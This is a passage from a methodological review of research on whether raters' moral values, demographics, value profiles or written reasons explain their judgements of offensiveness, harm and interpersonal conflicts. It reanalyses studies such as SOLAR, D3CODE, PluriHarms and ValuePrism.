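Comparing whole profiles may be too crude, because a dispute usually involves only a few values. In *Towards Characterizing Subjectivity of Individuals through Modeling Value Conflicts and Trade-offs* (2025), Lee and Goldwasser looked instead at which value a person favours when two conflict. They used the Reddit forum AmITheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The dataset contains 18,669 verdicts by the forum's eight most active commenters, who each judged between 1,782 and 2,857 situations. The commenters found the behaviour acceptable in about two-thirds of the verdicts.

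In the SOLAR method, a language model first lists the values that conflict in each situation and notes which ones the commenter favoured. Software then sorts similar values into 111 groups, so that "prioritizing girlfriend's plan to cook together" might become "partner's emotional needs". For a new situation, SOLAR finds five of the commenter's past comments that involved similar value conflicts, and GPT-4o uses them to predict the commenter's verdict.

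The commenters seemed to have different priorities. When respect for personal boundaries conflicted with social expectations, one favoured boundaries 90% of the time and another only 45%. To find out whether this information helped, Lee and Goldwasser gave GPT-4o comments chosen in other ways for comparison. They also tested the methods separately on controversial situations, where fewer than 70% of the forum's commenters had agreed on a verdict.

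| Past comments shown to GPT-4o | F1, all situations | F1, controversial situations |
|---|---|---|
| Random comments by other people | 0.722 | 0.527 |
| Random comments by the same person | 0.750 | 0.554 |
| Comments on similar situations | 0.768 | 0.557 |
| The same, but including different verdicts | 0.774 | 0.575 |
| Comments with similar Schwartz values | 0.758 | 0.550 |
| Comments with similar value conflicts (SOLAR) | 0.781 | 0.606 |

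GPT-4o scored 0.722 when given comments by other people, which contained no information about the person whose verdict it had to predict. Most of its success therefore came from judging the situations as most people would. SOLAR beat the best method without values by only 0.006, which could easily be chance with about 5,600 test verdicts. Its lead over the other GPT-4o methods was larger on controversial situations, where knowing someone's values should matter most. But RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on each person's past verdicts without value labels, scored 0.600 on these situations, almost as high as SOLAR.

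SOLAR therefore only partly meets the requirement that values predict verdicts on new items. It predicts verdicts on new situations, but it uses the values only to choose which past comments GPT-4o reads. Those comments contain the person's earlier verdicts and reasons, so GPT-4o may rely on these rather than on any ranking of values. The values also come from comments written to justify verdicts, and nobody gave the eight commenters a questionnaire or asked them whether the inferred priorities were right.

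Schwartz's values did worse than simply choosing comments on similar situations. Lee and Goldwasser suspect that ten values are too abstract for everyday conflicts. Quarrels over a wedding invitation and over a sick parent may both involve benevolence, but someone's verdict on one may be little help in predicting their verdict on the other.

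## Do raters' values predict what they find offensive or unsafe?

Most of the Reddit research used software to infer people's values from their writing. Other researchers have measured raters' values with questionnaires and compared the answers with how the same people rated offensive comments and risky requests to chatbots. People who care more about protecting others tend to find slightly more content offensive, but the link is too weak to predict much about how any one person will judge a comment.

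### Care and purity in 21 countries

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to judge social media comments in English. Each person rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" (0) to "extremely offensive" (4). The countries belonged to eight regions, and at least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. The team chose half of the comments because earlier ratings suggested people would disagree about them. Another 40% mentioned groups defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the rest expressed moral sentiments.

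The raters then filled in a 36-statement version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire that splits fairness into equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (rewards according to merit). Each rater received six scores from 1 to 5, for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity.

Average ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and in East Asia and Vietnam to 1.19 in the Arab countries. These differences remained when the team accounted for age, gender or social status. They were slightly smaller among the half of raters who had received a definition of "extremely offensive".

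To find out where the variation in ratings came from, the team used a mixed-effects model, which splits each rating into several parts:

rating = overall average + region + country + rater + comment + remainder

The "rater" part is how readily someone finds comments offensive compared with other people in the same country. It accounted for 39.5% of the variation, while country accounted for 2.9% and region for 0.7%.

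The team then tested whether regions differ in their ratings partly because they differ in moral values. Only care and purity helped to explain the regional differences. To separate individuals from their countries, the team split each person's care score into two parts:

care score = country's average + person's difference from that average

Raters who scored one point above their country's average on care gave ratings 0.14 points higher on average. For purity, the figure was 0.05.

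### Do moral values matter more than region?

The published figures don't support Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' conclusion that moral values play "a far more important role" than region in what people find offensive. Xu and Jurgens repeat the claim in their survey. The 39.5% covers everything that makes one rater harsher than another, which may include moral values but also includes mood, personal experience and how each rater uses a five-point scale.

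The size of that part depends on how much care scores vary, which the team doesn't report in the main results. A standard deviation of one point would be generous for a scale from 1 to 5. The variance of the ratings was about 1.8, judging by the standard deviations for four of the regions. Care would then account for about 1% of the variation:

(0.14 × 1)² ÷ 1.8 ≈ 0.011

| Source of variation | Share of variation in ratings |
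|---|---|
| Region | 0.7% |
| Country | 2.9% |
| Rater | 39.5% |
| Part of the rater's share due to care (generous estimate) | About 1% |
| Comment and remainder | 56.9% |

The gap between the highest and lowest regional averages is 0.39. Two people from the same country would have to differ by 2.8 points on care to produce a gap that large, on a scale that spans only four points. Random errors in the questionnaire probably make care look less important than it is, but correcting for them is unlikely to make it far more important than country.

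The team also argues that individual values matter more than the values typical of a country, because a country's average care score had no significant effect. But this effect was estimated at 0.27 per point, nearly twice the individual effect. The estimate was uncertain because the study compared only 21 countries, so the true effect could be zero, or it could exceed the individual effect.

One country can change such results. Chinese raters gave unusually low ratings, averaging below 0.6, and more than two-thirds of them were aged between 30 and 50. People in countries culturally closer to the United States gave significantly lower ratings when China was excluded (p = 0.005), but not when it was included (p = 0.18). The link with care was also reversed in the region that includes China, where people who scored higher on care found comments slightly less offensive.

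Another weakness is that raters completed the values questionnaire after judging 40 comments. Some of the comments were insulting, and reading them may have affected how strongly raters agreed that people should be kind to one another. The study therefore doesn't meet the first requirement for answering the circularity objection, which is to measure values before collecting verdicts.

### Grouping raters by their morals

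The same four researchers published their data as a dataset called D3CODE. In the paper that introduces it, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, compared region and morality in another way. They used software to sort the raters into six groups with similar scores on the moral foundations, then asked whether people in the same moral group agreed about offensiveness more than people from the same region did. Their measure was:

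group association index = agreement within a group ÷ agreement between its members and outsiders

An index above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with everyone else.

| Raters grouped by | Index for each group | Groups significantly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Region | 1.36, 1.31, 1.22, 1.17, 1.15, 1.15, 1.04, 1.00 | 6 of 8 |
| Moral scores | 1.46, 1.05, 1.04, 1.00, 0.97, 0.75 | 1 of 6 |

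Three regions and one moral group remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. One moral group had the highest index, but the others scored only slightly above chance, or below it. Raters from the same region were therefore usually more likely to agree than raters with similar moral scores.

The test may understate how well moral values predict raters' judgements, because the groups partly reflect how readily people agree with any questionnaire statement. One group agreed most with the statements about all six foundations, and another agreed least with most of them. The second group had the index of 0.75, which means its members agreed with one another less than with outsiders. They may have had little in common except a reluctance to agree with statements. Researchers usually correct for this in Schwartz's questionnaires by subtracting each person's average rating, but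 Davani and colleagues don't report doing so.

Agreement was low both within regions (0.09 to 0.14 on a chance-corrected measure) and within moral groups (0.07 to 0.18). This was partly because the team had looked for comments that would divide people. One comment asked whether growing American support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Most raters in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America, and India and Singapore found it offensive. Most raters in the other four regions did not. Those four included sub-Saharan Africa and western Europe, although raters in these two regions tended to belong to different moral groups.

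### Culture against age, gender and ethnicity

Judgements of offensiveness may differ from other safety judgements, so *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) reanalysed eight datasets of safety ratings, including D3CODE. It assigned each rater to a cultural zone, a group of countries with similar average answers to the World Values Survey and a similar history. The zone indicates which values are common where a rater comes from, but the rater may not share them.

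For each dataset, the researchers began with a model that included only which rater had judged which item. They then added either demographics (age, gender and, where available, ethnicity) or cultural zones, and measured how much of the difference between raters each explained.

| Dataset | What people judged | Explained by demographics | Explained by cultural zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVE | Safety of AI-generated images | 8.9% | 2.6% |
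| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in AI-generated images | 4.4% | 18.4% |
| PRISM | Safety of chatbot conversations | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 7.4% | 7.6% |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 10.5% | 1.7% |
| D3CODE | Offensiveness | 0.8% | 5.2% |
| CREHate | Toxicity | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| Severity | Severity of harmful topics | 1.6% | 3.3% |

On average, each explains only about 5% of the differences between raters, and a smaller share of all the variation in ratings. In D3CODE, rater, country and region together make up about 43% of the variation, so 5.2% of that is about 2% of the total.

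Culture's high result in CulturalFrames (18.4%) may come partly from the images, because raters from each culture judged their own set. The low result for demographics in D3CODE may be due to the dataset's lack of information about ethnicity. After Saakyan and colleagues took demographics (age, gender and ethnicity) into account, cultural zones still improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets, though usually not by much.

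### Which traits survive a stricter test

With enough traits and ratings, researchers will find some significant links by chance. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, guarded against this with a model that pushes weak or uncertain effects towards zero. They applied it to four datasets of harmful language, using up to 19 facts about each rater and hundreds of features of the text, such as the number of slurs. They counted an effect as surviving if its 90% credible interval (the range with a 90% probability of containing the true value, under the model) excluded zero.

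For D3CODE, they divided the raters randomly into two halves and ran the model on each. Care was the only trait that independently predicted the ratings in both halves. Age, gender, country, social status and the other five moral foundations did not, including purity, which Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had also emphasised. This is good evidence that the link with care is real, though both halves come from the same study.

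In two other datasets, POPQUORN (offensiveness) and Measuring Hate Speech, no individual trait remained a predictor of ratings. Neither dataset includes a values questionnaire, but both record political views, so these are null results for politics as well as demographics. POPQUORN's creators had found differences between demographic groups. Maurer and colleagues suspect that these disappeared because their model allowed for each rater's general tendency to give high or low ratings. If a lenient 60-year-old rates 50 comments, a model that ignores this tendency will treat the ratings as 50 separate pieces of evidence that older people are lenient.

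Political views did matter in combination with other factors. In the hate speech data, older people gave lower ratings than younger people among strong conservatives, but higher ratings among strong liberals. Maurer and colleagues also cite a finding by Maarten Sap and others that conservative raters considered anti-Black statements less toxic than other raters did, but texts in African American English more toxic. Averaging ratings over both kinds of text could make politics look irrelevant.

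In the last dataset, a collection of toxic comments, two answers predicted the ratings in all three samples the team analysed. These were whether the rater would be fine with seeing the comment and whether the rater thought a website should remove it. Neither answer explains much about why a rater finds a comment toxic, because each nearly repeats the rating.

### Schwartz values and requests to chatbots

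None of these datasets includes Schwartz's values. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) measured them, along with moral foundations, empathy, political views and demographics. In that study, 100 Americans rated how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Most requests were borderline, such as a question about which objects academic papers most often mention in cases of self-harm.

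The team used R² to measure how much of the variation in ratings different factors could explain, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Features of the request, such as whether it involved crime or harm to children, had an R² of 0.273. The raters' traits had an R² of 0.023, or 0.069 when the model included combinations of traits, such as education and empathy together.

Li and colleagues point out that traits can't explain why people rate one request as more harmful than another, so a low R² is unsurprising. But even 0.023 may be mostly chance, because they tested 13 traits on only 100 people. On average, 13 sets of random numbers would account for about 13% of the differences between 100 people's average ratings. If those differences made up a fifth of all the variation in ratings, random numbers would give an R² of about 0.026. The figure for combinations of traits may also be mostly chance, because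 the model had many more combinations than single traits to choose from.

The study also shows little about whether people who hold a particular Schwartz value, such as security, see more harm in these requests, because the team merged 21 psychological measures into three broad factors before the analysis. They describe these factors as only "weakly interpretable". One contrasts power and authority with universalism and benevolence, and another contrasts tradition, authority and purity with pleasure and excitement.

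Experience of online abuse and frequent use of social media were the strongest predictors of high ratings. More educated people, men and liberals tended to give lower ratings. These results are uncertain for the same reason that the R² is, and the model did not account for each rater's general leniency.

### Reasons in the raters' own words

A questionnaire measures what someone values in general, which may not be what they had in mind when they judged a particular text. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) looked instead at the reasons raters gave. They recruited 637 people of different ages, genders and ethnicities, who each rated about 50 AI-generated images from a collection of 1,000. The images came from prompts written to try to make image generators produce harmful pictures. Raters scored each image from 0 to 4 for harm to themselves and for harm to others, and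 could add a comment. They left 5,372 comments, covering 16.8% of their ratings.

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the comments with the six moral foundations, and it assigned at least one foundation to 24.4% of them. For example, one rater wrote that an image of early pregnancy contained nudity and favoured one ethnicity although the prompt hadn't mentioned any. GPT-4o labelled this comment with purity and equality.

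Comments that expressed care were associated with harm ratings 0.79 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4, those that expressed equality with ratings 0.76 points higher, and those that expressed purity with ratings 0.85 points higher. These are large differences. By comparison, women's average rating for harm to themselves was 0.21 points above men's, and the largest gap between ethnic groups was 0.39 points.

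This is close to a direct test of whether value labels can explain verdicts. Unlike Touché's labels, these describe the values people cited. Each person judged an image and wrote the reason for that verdict, so if value labels can explain verdicts at all, they should do so here.

But a comment written with a rating can't show what caused the rating. Raters who have just called an image very harmful will naturally write about harm, whatever made them dislike it, while raters who find it harmless have little reason to mention morality at all. The labels also overlap in meaning with the ratings. A comment that an image could traumatise people expresses care, but it also says that the image is harmful.

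The images themselves could also produce the link. A picture of an injured baby will attract more comments about care and higher harm ratings than a picture of two cowboys, even if all the raters have identical values. Wang and colleagues don't report comparing raters who cited different values for the same image, which would show whether the reasons go with disagreement. The comments also come mainly from raters who commented often. A third of the raters wrote none, while 90 wrote more than 20 each.

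The team tested whether people disagreed more about images that attracted moral comments. Comments expressing care or purity were each associated with slightly lower agreement about the image, by 0.04. The other four foundations, including equality, had no significant link with agreement. The weak result for care and purity may have little to do with values, because raters probably agree about obviously harmless images and have nothing moral to write about them. Li and colleagues similarly found that people disagreed less about harmless chatbot requests than about those with a moderate or fairly high level of harm.

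Some of the disagreement was about what an image showed. The prompt for one image was "Red paint over man sleeping". One rater wrote that it showed a man covered in blood, and another pointed out that the description called it paint. Both may care equally about violence. Researchers could show the prompt to only half of the raters. If those raters gave lower ratings than the rest, and the difference was largest among people who score highly on care, that would be better evidence that concern about harm had caused the higher ratings.

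### From averages to individuals

The ecological fallacy is treating a group's average as a fact about each of its members. The figures from the 21-country study show how misleading that would be. If people's general tendencies follow a bell curve, and one person from the Arab countries and one from Oceania each rate many comments, the person from the Arab countries will give the higher average rating about 63% of the time. If two people from the same country differ by one point on care, the one with the higher care score will give the higher average rating about 55% of the time, barely above chance.

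Averages also hide differences that depend on the content. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares toxicity ratings from raters who belong to the group that a text targets with ratings from those who don't. Outsiders gave lower ratings than group members to texts about Asian people, but higher ratings to texts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. In Wang and colleagues' study, Black raters gave the highest average ratings for harm to themselves. Yet for one image whose prompt involved the n-word, every Black rater called it safe and everyone else called it unsafe.

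The effect of values could also depend on the content being rated. Someone who scores highly on purity may object to nudity but not to a joke about immigrants, so a single figure for the effect of purity on all ratings would understate its influence on some of them. The values people hold may also affect what they notice, since Epstein and colleagues found that people were more likely to see some values if they held them. Maurer and colleagues' results for D3CODE support the idea that content matters. About 40% of the surviving effects were combinations of a rater's trait and particular kinds of words. For instance, women may give higher ratings than men to comments containing slurs about prostitution. But when the raters were split into two groups, only about half of all the surviving effects appeared in both, so many of these combinations may not hold for new raters.

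Group averages are still useful for deciding whom to recruit. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four broad cultural groups and looked for items that only one group would probably judge unsafe. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items fit. One was an angry comment about the Roman Catholic Church. None of the eight raters from more secular countries found it offensive, but all five from more traditional countries with a similar emphasis on self-expression did. A company that recruited only the first group would not find out that the comment caused offence. The 10% is a rough estimate, because many groups had only a few raters per item, and it falls to about 3% under a stricter definition.

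A person's earlier ratings predict what they will find harmful better than a value profile written from those ratings. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 predict how each person would rate 50 new requests. With no information about the person, its predictions were off by an average of 26 points out of 100. The error fell to 23 points when it had a value profile that a language model had written from 100 of the person's earlier ratings, and to 20 points when it had the ratings themselves. Giving it other people's average ratings for the same 100 requests left the error at 25 points, so most of the improvement came from information about the individual. The study did not make the obvious comparison with predictions based on each person's answers to the Schwartz questionnaire.

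## Would rankings, value profiles or written reasons be a better record?

A person's past ratings help predict their next one, but they don't show why the person gave it. A value label alone suggests a possible reason, but doesn't show whether that reason mattered to anyone. Researchers have tried to record more by marking whether each value counts for or against an action, working out how a person ranks values, describing a person's values in words, and asking raters for reasons. The records that take less effort to make mostly reorganise what researchers already know about a text or a rater, so to learn why two people disagree, researchers usually have to ask them something new.

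### Values for and against

The label "security" fits both the argument that street cameras help to catch muggers and the argument that stalkers could misuse them. ValuePrism, the dataset behind *Value Kaleidoscope*, lists values, rights and duties for about 31,000 everyday situations, and also records whether each one supports the action, opposes it or could do either. For example, honesty opposes telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, while the friend's well-being supports it.

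GPT-4 wrote all 218,000 entries, and three annotators checked each entry in a 10% sample. All three approved 91% of the values, rights and duties, and 87% of the directions. The team also asked them to add anything missing, but they did so only 0.35% of the time. This is weak evidence that the lists are complete, because approving a list is much less work than thinking of an addition.

The team then trained a language model called Kaleido on ValuePrism. For a new situation, Kaleido generates 100 possible values, rights and duties, discards irrelevant and repetitive ones, and estimates the relevance and direction of the rest. It can combine these into an overall judgment:

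judgment = sum of (relevance of each value × its direction)

The judgment is clear if the most relevant values all support it. It is close to an even split if, for example, honesty counts strongly against a lie and friendship counts almost as strongly for it. The team measured how evenly split the judgment was with entropy, which is highest when every possible judgment is equally likely, and expected people to disagree more about situations with high entropy.

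They tested this on two existing collections. One contained 687 moral scenarios classed as clear and 680 classed as ambiguous. The other contained social norms, with crowdworkers' estimates of how many people would agree with each. In both, high entropy helped identify the ambiguous or controversial cases, although Kaleido had not been trained to do this.

The second test is less convincing than it sounds. The team counted a norm as controversial if crowdworkers thought that fewer than half of people would agree with it. A norm that almost everyone rejects would therefore count as controversial, even though people hardly disagree about it. The crowdworkers were also guessing what others thought, so the test didn't use actual disagreements between raters.

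Even a perfect entropy score would show only that an item is likely to divide people, not who would take which side. Kaleido is also a poor guide to how many people think a value matters in a given situation. Its relevance scores had a correlation of only 0.25 to 0.31, depending on model size, with the share of people who called a value relevant.

A later experiment in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* tested how much knowing a value helps a program predict whether that value, as recorded in ValuePrism, supports or opposes an action. The program was right 59% of the time when given only the situation and 80% of the time when also given the value. But GPT-4 had decided whether each value supported or opposed the action, so the result shows how predictably GPT-4 applies a value. People may apply the same value less consistently, and they often weigh several at once.

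### Rankings from choices and reasons

Directions show which values conflict, and a ranking shows which of them a person puts first. Researchers can ask people to rank values directly, but the answers may have little to do with a particular decision. In *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024), Liscio, Siebert and colleagues instead inferred rankings from people's choices and the reasons given for those choices.

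Liscio and colleagues used a 2020 consultation in which 1,376 people advised the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân on its energy policy. Participants divided 100 points among six options, such as letting residents organise their own energy supply or leaving it to the market. They could also write a reason for each option they supported. Four annotators had already marked the values in these reasons, and the researchers used the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination.

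The full method has four main steps:

1. **Link values to options.** A value counts for an option if at least 20 participants' reasons for that option mentioned it. Everyone starts with the same links.
2. **Add up the points.** A value's score is the total number of points that the person gave to the options linked to it.
3. **Correct the links using the person's reasons.** If a reason mentions one value but leaves out another that currently ranks higher, the higher-ranked value no longer counts for that option. A similar rule deals with reasons for different options that contradict each other.
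4. **Add up the points again.** If two values are tied, one that the person mentioned goes above one that they didn't.

Suppose a participant called Ivan gives 60 points to the residents' option, because he thinks people should decide for themselves, and 40 to the market option, because it would save money. He is appealing to self-determination for the first option and cost-effectiveness for the second.

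| Value | Linked to residents' option | Linked to market option | Score from points | Score after reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | Yes | Yes | 100 | 40 |
| Nature and landscape | Yes | No | 60 | 60 |
| Leadership | Yes | Yes | 100 | 40 |
| Cooperation | Yes | Yes | 100 | 40 |
| Self-determination | Yes | No | 60 | 60 |

Judging by his points alone, Ivan cares least about self-determination and nature. After the correction, self-determination comes first, which fits what he wrote. But nature, which he never mentioned, comes second, ahead of cost-effectiveness. This happens because the third step removes only values that ranked above the one mentioned, and nature had been tied with self-determination.

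To test the method, two evaluators who knew the consultation read participants' choices and reasons, then judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, the full method matched them 2.64 times as often as points alone did. Counting how often each person mentioned a value did nearly as well as the full method, so the reasons seem to have contributed most of the improvement.

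However, points alone were an easy method to beat. Cost-effectiveness was linked to all six options, so it always received 100 points and came first or joint first for everyone. Liscio and colleagues also chose pairs of values from rankings on which their methods differed, which leaves out many cases that every method would get right. The evaluators agreed on only 45% of the comparisons they both made (a kappa of 0.247), and nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were correct.

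The reasons may also reflect how the options were worded. On average, leadership came last or nearly last when the team used only points, but first when they used only reasons. Of the 458 reasons that mentioned leadership, 349 were for an option called "The municipality takes the lead and unburdens you". Some people may have cared deeply about leadership, but others may have just repeated the option's name.

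Liscio and colleagues favour reasons because of the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's argument that people who value something treat it as a reason when they decide what to do. If privacy matters to someone, they should consider it when choosing and be able to mention it afterwards. This seems reasonable for a consultation in which people have time to think. It is less safe for quick moral judgments, which Liscio and colleagues say they aren't trying to model, because people may find their reasons only after they have judged.

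### Asking people when their choices and reasons conflict

A conflict between someone's points and reasons could mean that software has misread the reasons, or that the person's choices don't fit what they wrote. Liscio and colleagues propose asking the people with the largest conflicts whether the software has interpreted their reasons correctly. It could then learn from their corrections and make fewer mistakes with everyone else.

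The conflict score comes from comparing each pair of values in the two rankings. A pair adds 2 if the rankings put it in opposite orders, and 1 if only one ranking ties the two values. Five values make ten pairs, so the maximum is 20. Ivan's score was 10, and the average was 8.

The team simulated the conversations by treating the annotators' existing labels as if the participants had supplied them. They first trained a program on 10% of the participants, then repeatedly added the 5% whose two rankings conflicted most. This worked no better than adding people at random, or than a standard method that picks the reasons for which the program's predictions are least certain.

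One explanation is that the measure counts not mentioning any values as conflict. If someone's reasons mention none of the five values, all five are tied in the ranking based on reasons. Comparing that ranking with any ranking without ties gives a score of 10, the same as Ivan's. The method did tend to select people who had written few reasons, and their answers gave the program little to learn from.

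Asking people may still be useful, despite the simulation's results. A real participant could explain that they supported the market option only because they distrust the municipality, which no annotator could have known. The larger obstacle may be getting people to answer. Even in the original consultation, 500 of the 1,376 participants gave no reason for any of their choices.

### Profiles written from past ratings

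If people have already rated many items, researchers can describe their values without asking more questions. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) reads some of a person's ratings and writes a profile of values or beliefs the person may have. Its instructions include "it is okay to be speculative". A profile might include a strong belief in individual liberty or a dislike of stereotypes.

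A second, smaller model reads the profile and predicts the same person's ratings of other items. The researchers trained it on half of the raters and tested it on the other half. To find out how much a profile helps, they compared this model with one that knew nothing about the rater:

information in the profile = average loss without it − average loss with it

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. For example, if the model gives that answer a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If a profile raises the probability to 0.6, the loss falls to 0.51, so the profile has supplied 0.18 nats of information. A profile that lowers the probability has a negative score.

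The researchers measured demographics and past ratings in the same way. The table shows the results for a survey of Americans' opinions, a collection of comments that might be hate speech, and a set of chatbot conversations that raters judged for safety.

| What the model knows about the rater | Opinions | Hate speech | Chatbot safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.128 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Value profile | 0.117 | 0.060 | 0.074 |
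| Four past ratings | 0.081 | 0.047 | 0.066 |
| Eight past ratings | 0.117 | 0.069 | 0.089 |
| Up to 32 past ratings (16 for chatbot safety) | 0.158 | 0.079 | 0.105 |

Value profiles were far more useful than demographics for hate speech and chatbot safety. Demographics did slightly better for opinions, mainly because they included political leaning. Knowing only whether someone was liberal or conservative accounted for 0.091 of the 0.128.

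A profile was as informative as four to eight past ratings, although the model that wrote it had usually seen more than that. Profiles kept 71% to 76% of the information in the largest set of past ratings. Their usefulness depends heavily on which model writes them. With profiles written by two smaller models, predictions about chatbot safety were slightly worse than predictions made with no information.

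Profiles left most of the uncertainty about each rating. For hate speech, a profile reduced the loss from 0.569 to 0.509, or by about 11%, and the reductions for the other two datasets were 11% and 12%. Past ratings reduced the loss further, so some of the remaining uncertainty must be predictable, and a fuller or more accurate profile might capture it. The researchers therefore go too far when they suggest treating the remainder as variation that would persist even if one knew the rater's values.

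Past ratings were also useful in a competition to predict how individual annotators would label irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) describes the overall winner, which used between 16 and 35 of each person's earlier answers on average. With only one earlier answer per person, its average error on the paraphrase task rose from 0.119 to 0.216. Removing demographic information made a significant difference only for irony, where the effect was small.

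A record chosen only because it predicts ratings well on average may work worst for the raters who disagree most with others, whose verdicts most need explaining. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of program that predict individual ratings. The programs generally did better for raters who tended to agree with others. Having more ratings from a rater wasn't significantly associated with better predictions.

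### Does a profile explain the ratings or compress them?

Suppose Erin calls most of the comments she reads harmless, and a language model concludes that she has a high tolerance for offensive language. That conclusion may help predict that she will call the next comment harmless too, but it hardly explains why. It only summarises her ratings as a value, so the circularity objection applies again.

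Many of the profiles seem to be of this kind. The researchers found that sorting raters into just two groups, each sharing one profile, kept 60% of the available information about chatbot safety ratings. One group's profile begins with "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior", and the other's with "Strong reaction to overt negativity or hate speech". These profiles mostly describe how readily someone calls a conversation unsafe. A strict rater might be worried about children, have suffered abuse online or use the scale differently.

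The profile doesn't have to come from the person it describes. With eight groups, the researchers gave each rater whichever of eight existing profiles best fitted their past ratings. These borrowed profiles supplied more information than profiles written for each individual for chatbot safety (0.098 compared with 0.074) and slightly more for opinions, but less for hate speech. This shows that a description can predict ratings well without detailed knowledge of the person's reasons, although a borrowed profile can still be true of someone, since people share values.

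The best evidence for the profiles is that the model's predictions fit what the profiles say. In one example, about whether it is moral not to get a vaccine, the model gave "moral" a probability of 92% when the profile described a strong belief in individual liberty, and "immoral" a probability of 94% when it put the collective good first. In a test on each dataset, a separate language model saw two profiles and two sets of predictions, and matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time. The profiles are therefore more than arbitrary codes for groups of raters. But the test can't show that a real person with those ratings holds those values. The researchers acknowledge that several sets of values could fit the same ratings and that the model may choose among them arbitrarily.

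If profiles capture people's reasons, they should help predict what people write to justify their answers. The researchers tested this on a small set of British opinions and found that profiles didn't significantly improve predictions, though the dataset may have been too small to reveal a benefit. Past answers did help, perhaps only because they showed how each person writes.

The researchers suggest letting people write their own profiles or correct ones written by a model. If Erin crossed out "tolerates offensive language" and wrote "thinks adults should be free to argue", researchers would learn something from her correction that they couldn't have learned from her ratings.

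### Highlighted words

Highlighting is a quick way for raters to show what influenced them. In HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts, three people labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that led them to that label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* reanalysed the posts on which raters were split between hate speech and offensive.

The study measured how similar two people's highlights were:

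overlap = words that both highlighted ÷ words that either highlighted

If one person highlights four words, and another highlights three of those and one more, the overlap is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs of people who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.770).

The study suggests that the raters had different thresholds for calling something hate speech, which is plausible for many posts. Two people could both highlight a slur, one believing that any slur is hateful and the other that it depends on whether the writer meant to attack a group. Their highlights would look the same, so highlights can't show what the thresholds are or where they come from.

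Despite its title, the study didn't measure any values. It had no questionnaire, no written reasons and no information about the raters' backgrounds. With only three raters per post, it also can't distinguish a lasting difference in thresholds from a careless answer, a limitation stated in the paper. Raters disagreed on 68% of the posts officially labelled offensive, compared with 51% of those labelled hate speech and 36% of those labelled normal. That pattern would be likely even without a conflict of values, because "offensive" is the middle category and a rater who rejects it can choose either "normal" or "hate speech".

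Highlights are more useful for finding out whether people noticed different things. If one rater marks an insult and another marks a later apology, their disagreement may be about which part of the post matters. If the highlights match, researchers need to ask another question to find out why the raters disagree.

### Reasons in sentences

An annotator can explain in a sentence how a word or fact led to a verdict, which isn't possible with a highlight. Writing the sentence takes more effort, though not necessarily much. In the *VariErr NLI* dataset, the annotators' explanations of their labels averaged 14 words.

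*Fine-Grained Perspectives* used these explanations to train two programs that predict each annotator's label and write a reason in that person's style. They had F1 scores of 0.92 and 0.94, compared with 0.71 for an earlier program that was given the annotator's identity but no explanations. This comparison isn't a fair test of whether explanations help, because the 0.71 comes from a previous study, the new programs' training text included the correct labels, and nobody ran the same program with and without the explanations.

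The written reasons were also much less accurate than the labels. Their similarity in meaning to the annotators' real explanations averaged only 0.51 to 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect match. A program can therefore predict someone's answer while giving a rather different reason from theirs. Sorensen's competition system also read the annotators' explanations where they existed, but he leaves it to future work to determine how much they helped.

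The Dutch energy study is better evidence for asking people for their reasons, since the values in those reasons matched the evaluators' judgments much more often than the points did. Reasons can also be informative about moral content. For example, concerns about care and purity accompanied higher harm ratings for AI-generated images. But in both studies, people gave their reasons after they had decided.

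Researchers could make written reasons easier to compare by asking people to write a sentence, then choose values from a list and rank them. The sentence would preserve anything the list left out. Asking for the ranking directly would also avoid the odd results of working it out from points, such as Ivan's supposed concern for the landscape.

### One record for two raters

This table shows what such a record could look like for the argument that a multi-party system would bring new and fresh ideas. The values that Alice and Bob saw in the argument are from Homayounirad and colleagues, and I invented everything else.

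| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdict** (1 = strongly disagree, 7 = strongly agree) | 6 | 2 |
| **Perceived values** in the argument | Universalism | Achievement; security: personal |
| **Cited values**, most important first | 1. Universalism (for): small groups deserve a say. 2. Achievement (against): coalitions are slow. | 1. Achievement (against): coalitions are slow. 2. Universalism (for): small groups deserve a say. |
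| **Factual belief:** small groups would gain influence | 90% likely | 85% likely |
| **Factual belief:** governments would get less done | 60% likely | 70% likely |
| **Repeat rating** after a month | 6, with the same values in the same order | 3, with the same values in the same order |

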